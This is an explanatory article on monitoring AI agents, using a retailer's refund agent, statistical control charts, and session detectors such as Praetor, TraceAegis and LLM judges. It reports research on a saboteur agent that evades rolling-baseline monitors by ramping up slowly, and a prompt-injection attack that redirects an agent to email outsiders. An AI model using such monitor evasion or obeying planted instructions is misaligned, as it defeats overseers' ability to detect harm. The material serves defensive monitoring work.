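AWS says that the dynamic baselines in its monitoring product catch drift that static thresholds miss. This may be true of a loose threshold set by hand, such as an alarm at 80% approval, but control limits from a sound launch period do catch steady drift. A rolling window can also raise false alarms after seasonal change. It would adjust to the Christmas returns during January and then flag the change back to 60% in February as a fault.

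### Learning agents and slow sabotage

Helm and colleagues tested fixed and rolling limits on simulated agents that had good reasons to change. In the main experiments, five agents shared 50 questions. The answers to 40 never changed, while each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing each round. Each agent began with the answers to its own share of the questions and could learn the rest only by asking the others. The agents used OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini and kept a searchable memory. Agents that did not favor recent memories soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, so a useful agent had to keep revising its answers.

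To monitor the group, the researchers converted the agents' answers into embeddings and measured how far these differed between agents and between rounds. They combined the distances into one number per round and plotted it on a control chart. With fixed limits based on rounds 100 to 300, the number later drifted below the lower limit repeatedly, although the agents were only learning. With limits based on the previous 200 rounds, it stayed mostly within them.

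The researchers then made one agent a saboteur. From round 400, it sometimes answered other agents with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. The rolling chart gave several alarms in a row when this rise took ten rounds, but when it took 800, the chart's limits moved with the number it tracked, which stayed mostly within them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The honest agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast attack and then partly recovered, while the slow attack gradually reduced it to a lower level.

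To estimate how often the chart would raise an alarm, the team ran 100 replications each with no attack, an attack that ramped up over 100 rounds and one that ramped up over 800. Using a language model for this many runs would have cost too much, so the team used a simple program instead. The program repeated correct answers that it found in memory and passed on the planted phrase 80% of the time, roughly as often as the language model had. The 800-round attack set off fewer alarms than the 100-round attack at limits of two, three and five standard deviations. At five, the results were almost the same as with no attack.

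An appendix extends the simulation to as many as 100,000 agents, with 30 pairs of runs for each configuration. In one configuration, 100 saboteurs (0.1% of the population) planted the phrase in the memories of 57% of the honest agents, and the chart gave fewer alarms than in matched runs without saboteurs. However, alarms were rare in these runs, and several comparisons rest on four or fewer alarms. With only 50 questions, a single saboteur reached every honest agent, but the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in groups of 1,000 or more.

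If behaviour shifts suddenly and permanently, a chart with a window of w rounds has at most w rounds to detect the change. After that, every value in the window reflects the new behaviour, so the chart treats it as normal. A saboteur can exploit this by spreading a fixed expected number of bad answers over more and more windows. The total effect stays the same, but the change within any one window shrinks towards zero, and the chance of an alarm falls towards the ordinary false-alarm rate.

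The theorem applies only to effects up to a certain size, and it requires enough saboteurs to make the outcome reliable. It also assumes that the monitored values are independent and follow one stable distribution when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption did not hold in their simulation. They also assume, rather than derive, the conditions that link bad answers to movements of the chart.

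A second theorem describes a trade-off: rolling limits avoid false alarms when an agent is learning but miss slow sabotage, while fixed limits catch sabotage at the expense of those false alarms. The proof covers only the missed sabotage and the false alarms, and does not show that a fixed chart catches every form of sabotage. The paper also conjectures that no monitoring procedure can allow all genuine learning and still detect every adversary. Nobody has proved this, and the simulation suggests one reason not to apply it too broadly. The honest agents' accuracy visibly fell, so a monitor with access to correct answers would have had evidence that the chart lacked. The retailer sometimes has that access, since it can recheck a decision against its returns policy.

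The simulated agents were also much simpler than a refund agent. They answered questions from memory and used no business tools, and their saboteur did not adapt to the monitor. The researchers calculated each round's number from the whole run, including later rounds, which a live monitor could not do. A live monitor would need a reference period to set its scale, and an adversary active in that period could influence the scale.

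### Adding up small deviations

An ordinary control chart, often called a Shewhart chart after the statistician Walter Shewhart, judges each day separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the deviations up. It first converts each day's rate into a standardised value y. Then it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + y − 0.5)

A second total tracks falls in the same way. The 0.5 is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and analysts usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when either total passes a limit, commonly 5.

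The refund agent's drift adds about 0.2 standard deviations each day. If we measure against the fixed baseline and ignore noise, the total stays at zero for the first two days because the drift is still below the allowance. It reaches 0.11 on day 3, 1.67 on day 6 and 5.07 on day 9, which triggers the alarm while approvals are still at 60.9%. By then the total has been above zero for seven days, so the retailer can tell roughly when the change started and where to begin reading cases. A Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm until day 15.

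An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths the daily rates instead. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. With a typical weight of 0.2, each day's plotted value is 20% of that day's rate plus 80% of the previous plotted value. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the limits can be narrower. For the refund agent, they would settle at about 59.5% and 60.5%, and the drift would cross the upper limit on day 9 as well.

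The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations before an alarm, assuming the baseline mean and standard deviation are known. The CUSUM uses the allowance and limit given above, and the EWMA uses a weight of 0.2.

| Size of a sudden, lasting shift | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarm) | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
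| 0.5 standard deviations | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1 standard deviation | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

A shift of one standard deviation means 49 extra approvals a day. On average, the retailer would notice it after about 44 days with a Shewhart chart and after about 10 with either of the other two charts. Those two also give fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so analysts often run it together with a CUSUM.

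These methods work only to the extent that their baseline stays fixed. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM with a rolling reference also absorbs a lasting shift, and that an adversary can keep each step below the allowance. The refund agent drifts too fast to avoid detection this way. Against a 30-day window, its standardised value rises well above the allowance of 0.5, and the total would pass 5 on about day 11. But a drift slower than about 0.016 points a day would never exceed the allowance by itself. Random variation would still trigger occasional alarms, more often than on a stable process, but approvals could rise to 66% over a year with no clear signal. A fixed reference catches this slow drift but brings back the false alarms about legitimate change.

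### Model and prompt updates

A new model or prompt can change the agent's behaviour overnight, and its old record then no longer shows what is normal. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats such changes as new regimes rather than isolated errors. The paper proposes change-point detection, a family of methods that includes CUSUM. These methods calculate a statistic from all the scores so far and raise an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a limit. The analyst sets this limit to control false alarms while the old regime holds. Xie argues that after a change, an operator may have to suspend guarantees based on the old calibration and rebuild them. The paper is a discussion and reports no experiment of its own.

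If the retailer made the update itself, it knows the date and does not have to detect the break. It can rerun yesterday's 10,000 requests through the new version, without paying anyone, and compare the decisions one by one. This reveals changes that a chart of the approval rate would not show. If the new version approves 300 requests the old one refused and refuses 300 the old one approved, the approval rate is still 60%, but 600 customers receive a different answer.

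The retailer should read a sample of the changed decisions before it starts a new baseline. If it resets the baseline automatically at every update, any mistake the update introduces will count as normal from the first day. An agent whose prompt changes every week will also never complete the two to four weeks that AWS recommends. But if the rerun shows no change for a type of request, the retailer can carry that type's history over to the new version.

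A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers. The retailer then needs charts to find when the agent's behavior changed, and a list of known updates to rule out its own changes. AWS recommends showing anomalies alongside deployment events for this reason.

After a known update or repair, the retailer can make a CUSUM more sensitive by starting its total at half the limit instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35. False alarms become slightly more frequent, from one in 465 observations to one in 430.

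### Keeping a fixed and a rolling baseline together

Fixed and rolling baselines fail in different circumstances, so the retailer can run both and compare their alarms. A sudden fault sets off both charts on the same day. If only the fixed chart goes off, day after day, the agent or its work has gradually moved to a new level. If only the rolling chart goes off, the behaviour has changed quickly but is still within its original range, as when approvals fall back to 60% after Christmas.

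In the drift example, the fixed chart begins to give alarms around the second week, while the rolling chart gives few. Neither chart shows whether the extra approvals are justified, so somebody has to read recent approvals and judge whether the agent should have refused them. If customers are now sending better claims, the retailer can accept the new level, record who accepted it and why, and calculate new fixed limits. If the agent has become too lenient, the retailer keeps the existing limits until it has corrected the agent.

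Under this procedure, reviewers can still accept a large change in small steps. One may accept a rise from 60% to 61.5%, another may accept 63% two weeks later, and after four such decisions the approval rate is at 66% again. Each rise seemed small to the person who accepted it, just as each day's change was too small for the rolling window to flag. The retailer should therefore keep the launch baseline after replacing it and show the total change since launch whenever it asks reviewers to accept a new level.

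## Detecting unusual sessions

A control chart can show that the refund agent approved too many requests on Tuesday, but not which sessions went wrong. To choose cases for its reviewers, the retailer needs a detector that examines sessions one at a time. Researchers call almost all such programs anomaly detectors, but some measure how far a session departs from past behaviour, while others judge whether the agent acted correctly, regardless of what it did before.

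### Permitted sequences

A behavioural firewall compares each tool call with sequences the agent has used before and blocks the call if it does not match them. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes one called Praetor. The idea comes from intrusion detection, where researchers in the 1990s recognised normal Unix programs by short sequences of their system calls.

Praetor starts from past runs that somebody has verified as harmless. A profiling program turns them into a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Each state consists of a tool and up to three tools the agent called just before it. A refund call after a policy check is therefore a different state from one straight after an order lookup. The program permits a move between two states if a verified run made that move.

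Each permitted move also has limits on the call's arguments. A number must fall between the smallest and largest values in the verified runs, with 5% leeway at each end. A category must have occurred before. The embedding of any free text must be within a certain distance of the centre of the past values' embeddings. The program also deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, because so few examples give unreliable limits. Taken literally, this rule would also delete the last step of every run, so the working program presumably makes an exception.

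Suppose the retailer compiles a model from 500 verified sessions, in which the agent approved 300 refunds and refused 200 requests. In six of the approved sessions, the payment service rejected the first refund call and the agent tried again. The coffee-machine session would pass through the model as follows:

| Call | Tools the model permits next | Limits on the arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
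| Look up the order | Look up | An order number like past ones | Allowed |
| Check the returns policy | Check policy | A known product category | Allowed |
| Refund $180 | Refund, email | $5.70 to $1,260 | Allowed |
| Refund $180 | Refund, email | $19 to $252 | Allowed |
| Email the customer | Email | Text close to past refund emails | Allowed |

The firewall allows the second refund because the agent has retried refunds before. The firewall's model contains tool names and arguments but no results, so it cannot distinguish a retry after a rejected payment from a retry after a payment that went through. The $252 limit comes from the largest of the six earlier retries, $240. If that retry had been $160, the limit would have been $168 and the firewall would have stopped the double payment by luck.

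The retailer could leave the six retries out of the verified runs. The firewall would then block the second refund before any money moved, which a detector that analyzes finished sessions cannot do. But the firewall would also block every legitimate retry.

Praetor is better at stopping new sequences. Dang gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. An attacker plants an instruction to skip the summary and email an outside address. A firewall that examines each call separately may find nothing wrong with the email. Praetor blocks it because no verified run went straight from reading a ticket to sending an email.

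Dang evaluated Praetor on manufactured attacks from the Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents, and normal runs from ToolBench, another collection. For the customer-service agent, Dang built the model from 400 normal runs and tested it for false alarms on another 100. Across three scenarios with fixed workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded with Praetor, compared with 79.0% without protection, 32.9% with a filter on the agent's inputs and 12.8% with Aegis, a firewall that examines each call on its own. Praetor caused two of the 100 normal test runs to fail, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

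Because the normal runs and the attacks came from different collections, some attacks may have stood out for reasons unrelated to harm. In the customer-service scenario, Praetor stopped 42% of the attempts at multi-step data theft because they ended with a tool absent from the normal runs. A list of permitted tools would also have stopped these attempts. The sequence mattered more in a scenario with 45 tools, where only 15% of the attempts failed for this reason.

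The number of preceding tools in each state has to suit the work. When Dang reduced it from three to two, 45% of attacks that began with harmless steps succeeded, compared with none at three. With five, 7.1% of normal runs failed because the longer histories spread the same examples over more states, leaving too few in many of them. Limits on text are a weaker defence than checks on tool sequences. After an attacker's program replaced words with synonyms, 18% of 500 malicious values passed. An exact list of permitted values for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, but somebody has to keep the list complete.

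Praetor adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a call. Most of the work is in verifying the original runs and approving legitimate new ones, and it grows when the agent's tools change. Praetor was less effective for agents whose normal behaviour varied more, because the model had to permit more. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against one such agent, a travel planner, and 12.6% against another, a research agent.

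*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact automata from example runs in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. *Sapien* (2026) instead compiles its automaton from a written policy and denies any call the policy does not cover. It also keeps the details of completed calls, so rules for later calls can depend on them. The retailer could use this to permit a second refund on an order only if the payment service rejected the first. In the coffee-machine session, the first call got no reply, so the rule would stop the second.

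### Rules written from past sessions

An exact model of past sequences works poorly when an agent can do the same job in several orders. A clinic's agent might send a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. In TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues put tools that appear in either order on the same level, and tools that depend on earlier results below them. TraceAegis then splits the patient's session into two units, one for each department.

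A language model reads each unit from the past sessions and writes a rule that links conditions to an action, such as knee pain to an orthopaedic referral. It then merges rules with the same sequence of tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both become grounds for the referral. A new session passes the first check if all its units have occurred before. If it passes, a language model checks whether its conditions resemble those in the rules. This second check is lenient, because two sets of conditions match if any item in one is similar in meaning to an item in the other.

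Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. For each agent, they produced 1,300 normal sessions and 300 faulty ones. Half of the faulty sessions had unfamiliar sequences of steps, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences but a wrong link between steps, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

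The researchers compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging sessions without the extracted rules. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis raised the score from 0.85 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.84 to 0.93 for purchasing. In the purchasing scenario, the first check detected all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models. TraceAegis detected between 64 and 130 of the 150 wrong links, depending on the model. Without the levels, the clinic score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B.

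In a separate test at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 faults planted in the sequences of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal sessions it flagged in that test.

TraceAegis would probably miss the double refund because it would split the coffee-machine session into units with one refund call each, and each unit would look ordinary. Its rules can also preserve an agent's mistakes. The language model could use the refund agent's history to write a rule that lists prepaid cards as a ground for refusal, and every further wrong refusal would satisfy that rule.

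### Learned reconstruction

A neural network can learn what normal sessions have in common without explicit rules. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a recurrent autoencoder, which processes an agent's steps in order.

The network receives each step as an embedding of 384 numbers and compresses the whole plan, however long, into 128 numbers. A five-step plan contains 1,920 numbers, so the network cannot copy them all. It has to learn regularities that let it rebuild normal plans from less information, such as that a policy check usually follows an order lookup. If a new plan breaks those regularities, the rebuilt steps will differ more from the real ones. A high reconstruction error therefore signals that the plan is unlike those in the training data.

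But a familiar plan may be wrong for the task. If a customer only wants to change her delivery address, a normal sequence that ends in a refund is a mistake. A second network therefore converts the task into 128 numbers too, and training moves each task closer to its own plan and away from the plans for other tasks. For one task and one competing plan, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

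loss = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where d is the distance between two lists of numbers. The first part is the contrastive loss. Suppose the address request lies 0.4 from its own plan and 1.1 from a refund plan. The contrastive loss is then 0.3, and it falls to zero once the refund plan is at least 1 farther away than the right plan.

Advani trained the detector Trajectory Guard on 5,752 normal plans from two public collections. For the main test, GPT-5 created 836 anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal plans. For example, it added a search for new applications to download to a plan for a phone company's customer. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score of 0.92 on these plans and 1,000 normal ones. Standard detectors that average the embeddings of all the steps scored at most 0.69, because averaging hides one odd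 step among many normal ones. Four language models acting as judges scored between 0.81 and 0.95, but took 557 to 892 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard on a graphics processor.

On validation data, the complete system also scored 0.92. It scored 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone, so reconstruction, which measures distance from normal sequences, was the less useful signal. The network still needed both to reach its best result.

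Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside datasets. It detected 86% of 3,802 anomalous sessions from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. The failure logs come closest to natural errors, since nobody created the failures by editing a correct plan. However, neither dataset contains normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

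The network handles long plans less well because it has to represent more steps with the same 128 numbers. The F1 score was 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of 11 or more. Long plans can have a high reconstruction error even when they are correct. The network also learns to reconstruct mistakes that recur throughout the training data.

### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier learns from examples of both correct and faulty sessions. Faulty sessions with precise labels are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues made them from correct ones in *TrajAD* (2026). They introduced a fault into a step, usually in the middle of a session. A language model then wrote the rest of the session as if the agent had made the mistake.

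In a correct version of the coffee-machine session, the third step is the only refund. A program could create a fault by replacing the reasoning before the refund with the claim that nine days is past the deadline. The language model would then write a refusal email. Because the fault's location is known, the program can label step three as the first faulty step without a person's help.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues paired 31,742 faulty sessions with their correct originals, for a total of 63,484. The tasks included mathematics, programming, web browsing and work in simulated physical environments. About a third of the faults made the task fail through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, about a third added useless steps such as loops, and about a third made the agent continue when the task was impossible or already finished. People who reviewed 500 of the sessions agreed with the type of fault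 in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a session and give a verdict, along with the number of the first faulty step. An operator can run this verifier every few steps. If it finds a fault, the agent returns to the state before the mistake and tries again. However, a refund agent cannot unsend an email or easily recover a payment.

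TrajAD detected faults with a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without TrajAD's training. The location test required the exact step and a description that resembled the label. TrajAD succeeded in 53.8% of cases, while none of the four untrained models reached 10%. The team required a description because models in early tests reached about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. But a program compared the wording of each description with the label, and TrajAD had learned from similar labels, so some of its advantage may reflect phrasing.

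All the faults in the training and test data came from the same process, so TrajAD might do worse on mistakes that agents make on their own. When trained without the simulated physical tasks, TrajAD detected faults in those tasks almost as well as with full training, but its score for locating the faults fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

TrajAD's training labels define what counts as correct, so it can flag a fault even when that fault is common in an agent's history. In one test session, it flagged a repeated cleaning action that an untrained model had missed because the task still ended successfully. It might flag the second coffee-machine refund for the same reason. To train a verifier on its own history, however, the retailer would first have to decide which sessions were correct. If it labeled past refusals correct without checking them, the verifier would learn to accept the mistaken refusals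 of prepaid cards.

### Language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can judge a session without special training. The retailer gives it the customer's request, the returns policy and the record of what the agent did, and asks whether the agent acted correctly. The model returns a verdict or score, usually with an explanation. Like OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, it needs no baseline and can flag even common mistakes.

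Some judges read a whole session at once. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, a judge receives up to hundreds of steps in a single request and decides which subgoal each step served and whether the step made progress. In *Counsel* (2026), a judge evaluates each step separately, using only the information the agent had at that moment. This approach works for a monitor that has to intervene during a session, and it keeps the judge from penalizing the agent for something that became clear only afterwards.

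A judge can miss an error if it is given too little of the session. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites research in which runs that broke the required procedure still passed checks of their final state, and evidence that language-model judges have difficulty recognising false claims that a task is complete. If a judge were given only the coffee-machine customer's request and the agent's last email, the $180 refund would look correct. With the full record, it could detect the unanswered first call and flag a possible double payment, but it could not confirm one.

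*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as a limit of passive judges, which have to decide from a fixed set of evidence. It surveys judges that are agents and can run checks before they reach a verdict. In the coffee machine example, such a judge could search the payment service's records and find both payments.

Judges also make mistakes about evidence they do have. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a correct session in a known way, then has a judge choose between the original and the damaged version. Its tests cover three weaknesses: preferring longer sessions, missing calls to nonexistent tools, and missing wrong argument values. The last would matter most to a refund team, because a judge that overlooks a wrong value could approve a payment of $1,800 instead of $180.

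The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods with five language models and found that no method was best throughout. In the hardest cases, different models erred in opposite directions. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that a judge may apply its criteria inconsistently from one reading to the next. The paper's monitor converts the agent's actions into a graph and uses fixed algorithms to look for problems, so the same session always gets the same result.

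Published scores for judges vary widely. The four judges Advani compared all had F1 scores above 0.8, while those Liu and colleagues compared ranged from 0.51 to 0.87. The judges were small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The judges also had no access to outside records that would settle a doubtful case.

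### Distance from history or correctness

Some methods measure how far a decision is from the agent's history, and others judge whether it is correct. Two of the refund agent's decisions show the difference. The agent correctly gave the hotel an unusual refund for eighty recalled kettles, and it wrongly refused a prepaid card, as it routinely does. The results below are what we would expect from each method if it worked as intended.

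| Method | What counts as an anomaly | Correct refund for eighty kettles | Wrong refusal of a prepaid card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural firewall | A call or value outside the verified runs | Blocks it | Allows it |
| TraceAegis | A sequence or condition outside rules from past sessions | May flag it | Passes it |
| Trajectory Guard | A plan unlike past plans, or unlike past plans for similar tasks | May flag it | Passes it |
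| TrajAD | A fault like those in its labelled examples | Passes it | Flags it only if the labels treat it as a fault |
| Language-model judge | A conflict with the task or the written policy | Passes it | Flags it if the policy settles the case |

The first three methods measure how far a session departs from history, not whether it is correct. Trajectory Guard compares plans with tasks, but it learned which plans suit which tasks from past examples. TraceAegis uses a language model, but only to compare new sessions with rules from old ones. To understand what an anomaly detector does, a buyer therefore needs to know where its examples of correct behaviour came from and who checked them.

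### Google's two-stage design

A language-model judge costs more to run than a simple statistical test, so some systems use the test to choose which sessions the judge reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, which combines statistical models with a language-model judge, at a conference in April 2026. It was in private preview in September, when Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* described how it works.

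In the first stage, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan all traffic and flag unusual sessions. In the second, a language model assesses whether the flagged sessions pose a threat. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also lists a third stage, which examines individual tool calls in sessions that need closer attention.

Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session produces no errors and breaks no explicit policy. The first stage flags it for its many repeated calls. The second stage analyzes the exchange, classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user, and reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. A wholesale buyer who needed the full list might produce a similar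 session, so the company would still have to find out who the user was.

The analysis runs outside the agent's live path, so it causes no delay, but it also cannot stop the action it is analyzing. An application can, however, retrieve the finding and block later tool calls. Google Cloud's overview gives no recall or false-positive rate for either stage.

Suppose the retailer builds a similar system, and its first stage forwards 500 of the day's 10,000 sessions. They include 40 of the 50 isolated errors, and the judge flags 36 of those. Overall recall is then

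40/50 × 36/40 = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If the judge also flags 10% of the 460 acceptable sessions it reads, the reviewers receive 82 cases instead of 500. But even a better judge could not raise recall above 80%, because it never receives the other ten errors.

Monitoring is less likely to catch the wrong refusals of prepaid cards, because a first stage based on the agent's history forwards few or none of them to the judge. A judge given the returns policy might identify all 300 as wrong, but it doesn't receive sessions that the first stage classifies as ordinary.

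Whether the saving justifies this depends on the number and length of the sessions. At a hypothetical two cents a session, the retailer would pay $10 a day for the judge with the first stage, and $200 a day to have it read every session. An organisation with millions of long sessions would save far more, and might not be able to afford to have the judge read them all.

Two detectors can also work in the opposite order, with the second checking the calls that the first accepts, including familiar ones. Dang sent the calls that passed Praetor to Aegis, which lowered the share of successful attacks from 2.2% to 0.8%. The disadvantage is that the second detector has to process nearly all the traffic, which is practical for a fast scanner but takes a lot of computation with a language model.

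### Choosing a detector

Permitted sequences suit agents with fixed workflows, such as processing refunds or resetting passwords. These agents use few tools in few orders, so people can verify normal runs, and an unfamiliar call is a good reason to stop. If the order varies but the same conditions should always lead to the same action, rules like those in TraceAegis are more practical. An organisation with thousands of normal examples and short plans could use learned reconstruction when it needs a fast score.

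Judges suit open-ended work better than detectors based on history. A research agent may answer a question correctly through a series of searches that no previous session contained, and a history-based detector would flag the session as unusual. A judge can accept an unfamiliar method if it serves the task, but the judge needs clear criteria and enough evidence, preferably including records from outside the agent. A trained verifier can help when the organisation knows which faults to expect and wants to find the first bad step, but someone has to produce reliable examples of those faults.

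The refund agent follows a fixed workflow, so the retailer could put a firewall in front of the payment tool and add a written rule that total refunds may not exceed the price. A judge could then check the finished sessions against the returns policy. It should check refusals as well as approvals, since a wrong refusal never reaches the payment tool.

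## Setting thresholds by cost and review capacity

With any detector, the retailer has to decide what score sends a case to a human reviewer. A low threshold catches more errors but also sends reviewers more acceptable decisions. The right threshold depends on how rare errors are, how many cases the reviewers can read and how much an error costs.

### Precision when errors are rare

Precision follows from the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. A share b × r of all decisions are errors that raise an alert, and a share (1 − b) × f are acceptable decisions that raise one. Therefore

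precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the refund detector has 80% recall for the isolated errors and a 2% false-positive rate. Each day it flags 40 of the 50 errors and 199 of the other 9,950 decisions, so its precision is 40/239, or 17%. The 9,950 include the 300 wrong refusals of prepaid cards, which a history-based detector scores like any other refusal.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

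Axelsson considered a hypothetical small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector caught both, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000. A later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false, though nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

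The same arithmetic gives the refund detector's precision at other settings:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Errors flagged | Acceptable decisions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 100% | 2% | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| 80% | 1% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.70% | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Catching every error would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%. A supplier's claim of high recall is therefore little help in predicting how much of the reviewers' time will go to false alarms.

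Rare errors also make the unflagged decisions look reassuring. At 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, 99.9% of unflagged decisions are free of isolated errors, but the figure would still be 99.5% if the retailer switched the detector off.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud-data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged as possible dangerous activity by AI agents or their users. It confirmed 21 detections and classed two more as candidates. Another 26 needed more context, and the remaining 561 were authorised engineering or security work. Precision was 3.4%, or at most 8% if every unresolved case was bad. Most of the legitimate sessions involved steps that resembled an attack, for example because an engineer was checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences.

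Snowflake reported these figures itself and does not present them as accuracy in production. They give precision but not recall, because all 610 sessions came from the detector's alerts, so the review could not count the dangerous sessions the detector missed. The detector also looks for dangerous behaviour rather than distance from past behaviour. But both kinds of detector face the same base-rate problem, and one confirmed case for every 29 reviews is a reason not to expect most alerts to be right.

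Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on its cost and the seriousness of what it finds. If each one took an analyst an hour, at $100 an hour, the 21 confirmed cases would have cost about $2,900 each to find. That would be cheap if they included the theft of a customer database, but expensive if they were all minor breaches of policy.

### Fitting alerts to capacity

At 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the retailer would receive 239 alerts a day, but its reviewers can read only 100. If they read the first 100 to arrive, they would find about 17 errors.

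With a higher threshold, the reviewers would find nearly twice as many errors, even though the detector would flag fewer errors. At 60% recall, it would flag 30 errors a day, which leaves the reviewers room for 70 false alerts, so the false-positive rate can be at most 70/9,950, or 0.70%. Only a test on real cases can show whether the detector achieves 60% recall at that rate.

If reviewers can read 100 alerts a day, an average of 100 a day is too many. If alerts arise independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly half of days would bring more than the reviewers can read. With no spare capacity, the backlog would tend to grow. If the threshold were set to produce an average of 80 alerts a day, the number would exceed capacity on only one or two days in a hundred, and on other days the reviewers could use the spare time to check cases that raised no alert.

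### When a review is worth its cost

Capacity limits how many cases reviewers can read, but how many they should read depends on expected costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule that the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it treats a case as something it probably isn't. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

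For the retailer, let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, c the cost of a review, L the loss from an uncorrected error and a the share of reviewed errors that the reviewers correct. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the retailer pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − a) × L. The review is worth its cost when

p > c / (a × L)

Suppose a review costs $5, an error costs $200, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors they read. Reviewing an incorrect refund then saves an average of $180, so a review saves more than it costs when the probability of error is above 5/180, or 2.8%. The retailer should therefore review a refund even if it is 97% likely to be correct.

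This rule applies to the least suspicious case that the reviewers read, not to the average alert. Suppose one detector can produce either 100 or 239 alerts a day, depending on its threshold. The lower threshold adds 139 reviews, which cost $695, and finds ten more errors, which saves $1,800. The limit of 100 reviews therefore costs the retailer about $1,100 a day, and it should hire more reviewers if it can find them at $5 a case. It might still choose to review fewer than 239 alerts, because some of the extra ones may have less than a 2.8% chance of being errors.

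If the retailer cannot hire more reviewers, those it has should read the cases in order of expected savings, p × a × L, rather than score. Reviewing a $30 phone case with a 20% chance of error saves $5.40 on average, while reviewing a $1,500 laptop with a 2% chance of error saves $27.

The rule requires a probability, but the detector's score isn't one. The retailer can estimate the probability of an error from past reviews by finding the share of errors among cases with similar scores. If 12 of 400 cases scoring between 3 and 4 were errors, the estimated probability is 3%, just above the threshold. With so few errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 5.2%.

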